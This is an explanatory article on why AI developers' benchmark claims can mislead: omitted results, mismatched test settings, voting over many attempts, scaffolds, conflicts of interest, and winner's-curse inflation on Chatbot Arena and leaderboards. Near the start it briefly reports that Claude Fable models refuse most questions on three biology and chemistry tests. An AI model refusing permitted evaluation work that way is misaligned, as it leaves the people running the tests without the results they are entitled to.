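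The cost of testing may explain why some results are missing. ARC Prize spent $26,098 and $18,817 on its two ARC-AGI-3 runs of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes. Sums like these could easily keep a university group from testing six models, but they are a less convincing excuse for a large developer, particularly one that has published results on other expensive tests.

OpenAI's tables have no scores for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on three biology and chemistry tests because, according to a footnote, the models refuse most of the questions. This is plausible, since *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the model handed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to an older Claude model. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also have no scores on the three tests, but the footnote doesn't cover them.

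Data rules can also keep a developer from having a score to publish. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, which is a problem for a benchmark that depends on hidden items. A commenter in alvis's forum thread *Claude Opus 5*, citing a post by ARC Prize, says this is why Fable had no ARC-AGI score. That would fit the empty Fable cells in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 row, but it fits less well with the Fable scores in the same table for the two older ARC-AGI tests. Those scores may come from a different source.

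When a result is missing and no reason is available, how suspicious a reader should be depends on how much more often the developer leaves out disappointing results than other results. If 30% of a developer's results are disappointing, and it leaves out 60% of those and 30% of the rest, then 46% of the missing results are disappointing. A gap in the table is then a slightly bad sign, but more than half of the missing results are still fine. If the developer leaves out good and bad results equally often, a gap doesn't make a disappointing result any more likely.

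The timing of a developer's explanation for dropping a benchmark is better evidence of its motive than the explanation itself, because an explanation published before the new model is tested can't depend on how the model did. Comparing several releases also helps, because a developer that drops tests for innocent reasons will sometimes drop ones on which it had the top score. OpenAI described FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench as saturated when its model had the top score in its table on all three. If it stops reporting them, it will give up three of its best results, and saturation will be a believable reason.

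Sometimes another source later publishes the missing score. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 has no row for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Eight days after the Fable launch, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. Fable was therefore about 0.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra, the strongest OpenAI model available when Anthropic published its table.

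A result like that would have been unremarkable, but it would have been one of the few rows in which Fable didn't lead. Newsroom America adds that Fable's score excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over, so Anthropic may have had a technical reason to leave the test out. The score shows that Fable didn't do very badly on Agents' Last Exam, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose other tests.

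## How do test settings change a published score?

How a developer runs a benchmark can change which model scores higher. In December 2023, Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that the benchmark's makers give for human experts. Google's product page compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4, the best earlier result. But GPT-4's score came from a test that gave it five example questions with answers before each new question, while Gemini Ultra's came from working through every question 32 times.

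The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, gives both models' scores under both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoning chains and a vote | 90.04% | 87.29% |

On MMLU, Gemini scored 2.7 points below GPT-4 when both models were given five examples, and about 2.7 points above it when both used 32 reasoning chains. The test has around 16,000 questions, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Switching from five examples to 32 reasoning chains raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9. The Gemini product page compared Gemini's score with 32 reasoning chains to GPT-4's score with five examples, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points.

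In the second method, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If enough of the answers agree, the test software accepts that answer. Otherwise it uses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without writing out any reasoning. Google set the agreement threshold using separate questions, not the test itself. The 90.0% is therefore a valid measure of how well Gemini does with 32 attempts at each question, but a user who asks only once can infer very little from it about whether Gemini is better than GPT-4.

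Google disclosed the mismatch in a footnote on the product page, which said that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques", but readers had to open the technical report to find out that the order reversed. The technical report has a similar mismatch. It claims a lead of more than five points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, by comparing Gemini's 62.4% from a vote among 32 attempts with GPT-4V's 56.8% from a single attempt. With one attempt each, the lead was 2.6 points. Google's release announcement, *Introducing Gemini*, used the single-attempt score of 59.4%.

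Giving every model the same prompt doesn't always make a comparison fair. Asking a model to reason step by step usually raises its score, but Chan notes that PaLM, an earlier Google model, often did worse that way. A comparison is also unfair if a developer tries many prompts on its own model and only one on a rival's.

### Sixty-four attempts per question

Majority voting helps most when a model's wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model solves a maths problem on 40% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. In a vote over 64 attempts, the right answer will almost always win. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer on half of its attempts, the right answer will win only about one such vote in five.

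A vote doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so people can use it in practice if they can run the extra attempts. Some testers use a looser rule and count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt had a 40% chance of being right, four attempts would give a score of 87%. That is a fair measure where software can check the answers, as with formal proofs, but elsewhere a user would have four answers and no way to tell which one to trust.

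Voting caused a public dispute in February 2025, when xAI published a chart of its Grok 3 models' results on AIME 2025. The chart showed both models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Data Phoenix gives the scores behind it:

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in the chart |

An OpenAI employee called xAI's Grok chart misleading because it left out o3-mini-high's score with voting. The OpenAI model led when every model had one attempt. According to ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babushkin insisted the company had done nothing wrong and pointed to OpenAI's own earlier charts. Even if his criticism of OpenAI was right, it didn't make the Grok chart a fair comparison.

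The test was also too small to show which model was better. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, as Analytics Insight's *Is xAI’s Grok 3 Claim Under Fire?* points out, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Grok 3 led by two questions with voting, and o3-mini-high led Grok 3 mini by less than two on a single attempt. xAI could have made a case for its smaller model without voting, since *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

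### GPT-5 on 477 of 500 tasks

A developer can also change a score by leaving out items. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5's score on the full benchmark could have been anywhere from 71.5%, if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, to 76.1%, if it had solved them all. A rival model that scored 73% on all 500 tasks could therefore be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it.

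OpenAI explained that the solutions to the 23 tasks, presumably the official ones, "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". If even the official solutions fail on a company's computers, it would be unfair to mark the model wrong on those tasks, so the 71.5% is a lower limit rather than a corrected score.

The omission also doesn't seem to have been designed to help GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had already used 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini, which it released months earlier, and OpenAI describes the 477 as a fixed subset. It is therefore fair to compare GPT-5 with o3, which scored 5.8 points lower at 69.1%. Anthropic also left out tasks when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, although Epoch AI says that Anthropic used all 500 for later releases.

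OpenAI listed the 23 tasks by name, so anyone with a rival's task-by-task results can recalculate the rival's score on the same 477. This makes OpenAI's footnote much more useful than Google's.

The same page describes two other changes to test settings. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt on SWE-bench Verified that told it to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI also tried the prompt on o3 and found no benefit, so the older model was not at a disadvantage. On MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation, OpenAI replaced the usual AI grader, GPT-4o, because it often misgraded answers. The new grader may well be more accurate, but readers can't compare GPT-5's 69.6% with scores given by the old one.

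### o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath, according to The Decoder. Rival models had scored about 2%. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI later published a third figure in its GPT-5 results.

| Date | Tester | Model and settings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Pre-release o3, heavy computing | 25.2% |
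| April 2025 | Epoch AI | Released o3 | About 10% |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | o3 at high effort, with Python | 15.8% |

The first score was probably accurate for the system that OpenAI tested. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a report on BusinessGhana. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's later one. The comparison with rivals was weaker because Chen compared an internal model that had a very large computing budget with products already on the market.

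Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page suggests three possible reasons for the gap between its o3 score and OpenAI's: a more powerful scaffold, more computing, or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Epoch AI's run, o3 solved about 29 problems. Even if the 290 included all 180 older problems, and all 29 solved problems were among those 180, o3 would have scored only about 16% on the older set.

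The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the pre-release o3, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's own figure from August 2025 is 9 points below the December score, which fits this account. Most of the 15-point gap therefore probably came from the changes in the model and its computing power.

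Epoch AI's settings may explain some of the remaining gap. In November 2025, it raised the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold, to 1,000,000 tokens (word fragments), because models kept running into the limit. The 10% may therefore understate what the released o3 could do. The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that it scored over 32% in OpenAI's test with a Python tool and 11% in Epoch AI's test with its own scaffold.

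OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI also has the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before that announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

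*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal, and argues that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. The deal was a conflict of interest, and the late disclosure made it worse. But it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and a model that had memorised them would be unlikely to fail about 90% of the problems in Epoch AI's test. Access to the problems could still have helped in other ways, for example by showing OpenAI what kinds of maths to train o3 on.

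### Scaffolds, tools and computers

The choice of scaffold can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

Tools can change a score too. With a Python tool, for example, a model can check thousands of cases by running code instead of reasoning through them. Using tools well is a real ability, and many products include tools, but a score with tools measures something different from a score without them. In its GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI warned readers not to directly compare AIME scores achieved with tools to those achieved without.

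The choice of hosting company can affect an open-weight model's score even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. The low scores therefore reflect the quality of the hosting far more than the model's knowledge of science.

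A faulty setup can also raise a score. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including later changes, so the model could read the existing solutions.

The test computer's memory and processor limits can also change a score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of limits, with the same scaffold and tasks each time. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

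Part of this effect came from crashes. As Anthropic raised the limits to three times the recommended resources, the share of tasks that failed because of the computing environment fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score hardly changed, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that level, extra memory helped the model solve more tasks. On one statistics task, some models start by installing several large Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the necessary maths themselves. Because tight limits favour economical programs and generous ones favour heavy tools, scores from the two settings are not comparable, though both are reasonable things to test.

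The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added about 1.5 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points on such tests unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0.

Small effects of settings are also easy to confuse with chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models with two scaffolds. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. If a developer changes a prompt and the score rises by two points in one run, the rise may be due to chance.

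### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it can be to decide which settings are fair. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%, which surprised OpenAI because the model had beaten much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

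OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old messages. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. (The 7.8% comes from a different set of games, so comparing it with 38.3% would exaggerate the effect.)

OpenAI argued that tests should match real use, and its products ChatGPT and Codex use both settings. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup without company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. Both arguments are reasonable, because a customer wants to know how well the product works, while someone comparing models needs to separate the model from the software around it. But a standard setup isn't necessarily neutral, because it can leave out a feature that one company's models rely on.

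ARC Prize now publishes results for both approaches. It tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort:

| Effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 points with the standard scaffold, but by only about 3 with OpenAI's features. The effect of one setting can therefore depend heavily on another. The gap between the scaffolds is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so a footnote that gives only the effort level may leave out the more important setting, the scaffold. The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels.

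At maximum effort, the run with the features OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra cost $17,332, while the run with the standard scaffold cost $26,098, so the features didn't raise the score by using more computing. The 99.9% is good evidence of what the model can do with those features. It would be misleading only if compared with a rival's score from the standard scaffold.

### Settings for the rival

A tester can give every model the same scaffold or try to get the best performance out of each one. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs all models on its dashboard with one simple command-line scaffold, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much AI can do. It also warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning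 the scaffold to the test.

Developers have good reason to test their models with strong settings, because a weak setup can hide abilities that customers will have. Stating those settings in a footnote is also real disclosure. But the comparison becomes unfair when a developer spends months on the setup for its own model and takes a rival's score from an old announcement or a default run. The lead then reflects both the difference between the models and the difference in effort, and a footnote rarely lets readers separate the two.

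To be comparable, scores must also come from the same version of a benchmark. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a corrected version 2.1. Scores for the 19 systems they tested rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking stayed almost the same. A new model's score on version 2.1 could look like a large advance over an old model's score on 2.0 even if most of the gain came from the repairs. The same applies to FrontierMath, whose June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page.

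If a developer can't test rival models under equal settings, it can at least use their best published scores. *The table was honest*, by Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes how xAI did this for Grok 4.6 in August 2026. According to a footnote, xAI used the best of each rival's self-reported or publicly available results. Rivals led in seven of the table's ten rows. This rule can still mix scores from different settings, but it is less likely to favor xAI's model than the Grok 3 chart was.

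## How much does picking the best of many results inflate a score?

Developers may test a model under several settings, or compare several versions before release, and publish the highest score. That score tends to overstate the model's performance even if every test was fair, an effect called the winner's curse. The size of the overstatement depends on how many scores the developer chose from and how noisy they were.

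### The best of N equal versions

Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, and their scores vary independently around the same true value, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The two scores will differ by about 1.13*σ* on average. The higher score is half that distance above their midpoint, and the midpoint equals the true value on average, so the higher score is too high by about 0.56*σ* on average.

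For *N* equal versions, the expected excess of the highest score is *c* · *σ*, where

*c* = ∫ *x* · *N* · *φ*(*x*) · *Φ*(*x*)^(*N* − 1) d*x*.

Here *φ*(*x*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *x*, and *Φ*(*x*)^(*N* − 1) is the probability that the other *N* − 1 scores all fall below *x*. The table applies the formula to a 200-item test on which every version has a true score of 90%, so *σ* is about 2.1 points.

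| Versions tested | Average excess of the best, in *σ* | Average excess in points | Chance that the best is at least 2*σ* too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.0 | 37% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.8 | 68% |

The first few extra versions matter most. Going from 10 versions to 50 adds less to the excess than going from one to three.

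The table overstates the effect if all the versions answer the same items. Questions that happen to suit one version tend to suit the others too, and picking the highest score doesn't select for luck they all share. If half the variance is shared, the excess for 10 versions falls from 3.3 points to 2.3.

OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra report the highest score from any effort level. If there were six levels and effort had no effect on GPQA Diamond accuracy, the best of the six scores would be too high by at most about 1.8 points on average. The actual inflation would be smaller because every run uses the same questions.

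Versions usually differ in quality as well. If their true scores have a standard deviation of *τ*, the highest of *N* measured scores will exceed the average version's true score by

*c* · √( *τ*² + *σ*² ).

On average, a share *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) of this excess is real, and the rest is luck. The real part comes from the developer finding a better version, which should keep its advantage on new items of the same kind.

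As a test saturates, luck makes up a larger part of the winner's excess over the group average. Suppose a group of versions averages 50% on a 200-item test, and their true scores vary as much as chance does. Half of the winner's excess is then real. On an easier test where the same versions average 95%, the logistic curve shrinks the true differences to about a fifth of their size, but it shrinks the noise only to a bit less than half. Luck now makes up about 84% of the excess. A new record on a saturated test is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a mid-scale record set by a similar number of standard errors.

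### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about picking the best result concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a UC Berkeley project. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) calls it one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and says that billions of dollars of investment depend on its scores.

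The Arena calculates the scores from the votes. If one model leads another by *D* points, its chance of winning a vote between them, leaving ties aside, is

1 / ( 1 + 10^(−*D*/400) ).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. After *n* votes against opponents of similar strength, a score has a standard error of about 347/√*n*, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes.

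*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, found that a few developers had tested many private versions on the Arena before release. They could then publish only the score of the version they preferred. Cohere has models on the Arena, so some of the researchers had a stake in the outcome.

To find the private versions, the researchers collected 5,864 Arena comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these questions didn't affect the ranking. The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic groups.

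A model's answer about its own origin isn't fully reliable. In replies from several private models run by the Arena's own team, the maker was given as OpenAI or Google. Some of the attributions to Meta depend on only one or a few replies, but others depend on dozens, and the Arena didn't dispute the count in its published response. Meta then made one model public, which entered the ranking in second place.

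If all 27 versions had been equally good and each had received 3,000 votes, the best score would have been about 13 points too high on average. This is only a rough guide, because the audit doesn't show how many of the versions were candidates for the same release, and the versions probably differed in quality.

The researchers also simulated the effect of private testing, using a family of versions with an average score of 1,200. Their paper's main text and an appendix put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions, but a summary box puts it at about 100 points for 10. The smaller gain requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the larger requires about 65. The appendix uses a spread of 20 points in a worked example, which fits the smaller gain much better. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the simulation.

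Even the 50-point gain comes mostly from real differences between the simulated versions. With 3,000 votes per version, chance contributes a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so real differences account for about 47 of the 50 points. The researchers count the whole gain as selection bias and point out that it persists however many votes the Arena collects. But a real difference doesn't mislead a user who wants to know how well the released model does in the Arena.

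The real part of the gain does matter to someone using the ranking to judge which company makes better models in general. In another simulation, a model family with a lower average score outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer tested several versions and submitted the best, while the other developer submitted only one.

### Two identical models, 17 points apart

The researchers also tested the effect on the Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with confidence intervals of roughly 20 points on either side.

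Noise alone could easily produce this 17-point gap. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, each score has a standard error of about 11 points and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 15, so the gap is only 1.1 standard errors. With this much noise, two identical models would score about 12 points apart on average, and picking the better score would overstate their true score by about 6 points on average.

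Yet four other models ranked between the two copies. Those four scored within 13 points of each other, from 1054 to 1067, so a small amount of luck was enough to move a model past all of them. When many models have similar scores, even slight inflation can change a model's rank considerably.

A second test used two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests that one version was better at winning Arena votes. The researchers describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of what they obtained, and the evidence is weaker if they picked this pair because of its large gap.

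Private testing can also give a developer useful data. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the two developers with the most Arena data each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In the paper's experiments, training a model on more Arena data improved its performance on ArenaHard, a related test, by up to 112% in relative terms.

The Arena objected that ArenaHard isn't representative of the Arena because it has a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge. The researchers answer that scores on the two have a 98.6% correlation. That is good evidence that ArenaHard ranks ordinary models in a similar order, but it doesn't show that a gain from training on Arena prompts would be equally large with human voters. Such a gain also wouldn't be luck, since the model would have become better at answering the kind of prompts that Arena visitors write.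 The larger share of votes reduces the role of luck, because more votes make a developer's scores less noisy.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. The announcement described the version as an experimental chat version, but many readers thought the score was for the released model. The downloadable model ranked far lower when the Arena later tested it.

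Luck would inflate the best score among 27 equal versions by only about 13 points, so a difference between the models explains a fall like that much better. Meta also denied training Llama 4 on test sets, but that doesn't settle whether the Arena score was a fair advertisement. Visitors write their own prompts, so the Arena has no fixed answer key for a model to memorise, and a version tuned to please voters could score well without training on test sets.

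### Do fresh votes remove the bias?

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argues that selection bias quickly goes to zero because its Arena keeps collecting new votes. It puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, compared with the 100 points it says *The Leaderboard Illusion* originally claimed.

The two sides are fairly close on how much luck raises the best score. For 50 equal versions with 3,000 votes each, *The Leaderboard Illusion* calculates an increase of 17.7 points, using the approximation *c* ≈ √(2 ln *N*). This approximation is too high for 50 versions, and the exact value of *c* gives about 14 points. Most of the disagreement is about whether real differences between versions should count as inflation. LMArena thinks it is good if private testing helps developers find their best model.

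The argument about fresh votes is correct in principle, because a vote cast after the developer has chosen a version can't have influenced the choice and is therefore unbiased. But if the published score pools old and new votes, the new ones only dilute the bias from the old votes. The bias halves once there are as many new votes as old ones.

The dilution may come too late for the launch, when most people look at the ranking. The Arena used to publish a privately tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so all of them could have come before the choice of which version to release. In that case, the best score among 27 equally good versions would be about 16 points too high on average. After 2,000 more votes, the point at which the Arena proposed to stop marking such scores as provisional, it would still be about 8 points too high. After 18,000 more,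 the excess would be under 2 points.

Fresh votes also help only if they are for the model people can use. More votes for the experimental version of Maverick would have improved the estimate of that version's score, but not of the released version's.

LMArena also denies that it favours large companies. It says that any developer may test as many versions as the system has capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024. It says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The audit also found more private models from Cohere than from either of those companies, though some of Cohere's were part of the experiment. Meta had far more than any of the three. Even if every developer may submit as many versions as it likes, the results aren't comparable if some submit dozens and others submit one.

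### Correcting the top score

A fixed benchmark has no stream of fresh votes. Its makers could write new items, but they can also estimate the inflation from the results they already have. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for whole leaderboards. They start with a table that shows how each entry did on each task. On the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026, this means 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold, and 500 tasks. The correction for first place then takes five steps:

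1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. Rank all 173 entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same entry's score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), where *m* is the number of tasks drawn and *N* is now the number in the benchmark. Here this is √(268/500), or 0.73.

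Each draw treats the full benchmark as the truth and the smaller sample as the benchmark. The winner usually scores higher on the drawn tasks than on all 500, and this excess can be measured. The last step is necessary because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full 500, so luck inflates its winner's score more.

Drawing 500 tasks each time would underestimate the effect of luck. Suppose two equally good entries are a point apart on the real leaderboard by chance. Every draw would start from that gap as though it were a true difference, so the entry that got lucky would win too often. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so the two switch places more often.

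Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 independent tasks. Each measured score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. For two equally good models, picking the higher score should inflate it by about 0.56 standard errors, or 1.3 points. In the simulation, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the winning score averaged 51.5%, while the winner's true score averaged 50.3%. The correction reduced this excess from 1.23 points to 0.22.

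On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place is 1.12 points. Two entries tie for first at 79.2%, so each gets the average of the corrections for first and second place, which is 0.90 points. This lowers their scores to 78.3%. The third entry falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the top two entries' lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

A correction of about one point is small for a contest with 173 entries. If all the entries were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be about 4.9 points too high. The correction is smaller because most entries are too far behind to win by luck, and the strong ones tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

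The correction applies when someone chooses an entry for its rank. A buyer who picks whichever entry is at the top of a leaderboard should expect a little less than its score shows. If the buyer decided in advance which entry to look up, its raw score doesn't need this adjustment, whatever its rank.

### Which ranks are secure?

In the same draws, the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified come first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry comes first 26.4% of the time. Both leaders use Claude Opus 4.5 with different scaffolds, while the third uses ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code. The leaderboard therefore gives only weak evidence about which combination of model and scaffold is best.

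Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the draws. The leaders' range is first to sixth. They then go down the leaderboard and add entries to the top tier as long as all the ranges in the tier share at least one rank. The top tier contains 13 entries, all of which could plausibly be sixth.

The top tier grows to 24 entries if the ranges cover 95% of the draws, and to 29 if they cover 99%. If tasks from the same software project rise and fall in difficulty together, the tier shrinks to four entries and the score correction hardly changes, although with only 12 projects this is a rough check.

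Entries in the same tier may not be equal. The last entry in one tier may also be very close to the first in the next, so a tier boundary doesn't prove a difference. The ranges for individual entries are more informative than the tier number.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction, so luck alone could produce gains of that size. Those seven could still be real improvements, because the correction comes from the 2026 leaderboard and the inflation of each earlier record may have been different.

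Xu and colleagues advise developers who claim a new record to lead by more than the estimated inflation. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't replace a direct comparison of the two entries. If their results differ on 50 of the 500 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even a lead of 0.9 points could easily be chance.

The correction varies widely across the 14 benchmarks in the study. Six of them show why:

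| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted top score | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

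Having few tasks inflates the top score more than having many entries does. AlpacaEval 2 has 208 entries and a correction of about half a point, while the airline test, which simulates customer service, has seven entries and a correction of about three points. The telecom test's correction is only 0.18 points because its leader is well ahead, but it rises to 1.05 points if the tasks within each of its three categories are related.

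Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces the inflation slowly. If the leading entries are equally good, halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks. On that assumption, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to cut the expected inflation of its top score from 1.12 points to 0.5.

### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the method by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves. They ranked the entries on one half, calculated the correction from that half alone, and checked the selected entry's score on the other half. Across 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73, and the error for second to fifth place by about half.

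Inflation on the full benchmarks is less than 2.38 points, because halving the number of tasks makes inflation about 1.4 times as large. The 2.38 points are also an average error, in which overestimates and underestimates from different splits of a benchmark cancel out. The correction removes the tendency to overstate scores but leaves most of the ordinary noise.

A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified tested the correction against known true scores. The correction cut the winner's average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in a single winning score (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The adjusted 78.3% is therefore a better estimate than 79.2%, but it can't be relied on to a tenth of a point.

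In the simulation, the method removed about 85% of the winner's excess, compared with 68% for the ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. An approach that estimates the excess by splitting the tasks in half removed nearly all of it, but its corrections varied more from one simulated benchmark to the next, so individual scores were slightly less accurate.

The correction worked better on some benchmarks than on others. In the half-split test, it reduced the first-place error on SWE-bench Verified from 1.96 points to 0.18, and on the instruction-following part of LiveBench from 7.8 points to 3.2. On the airline benchmark it overcorrected, turning an overstatement of 4.4 points into an understatement of 1.6. The LiveBench part and the airline benchmark have only 50 tasks each, so each half had 25.

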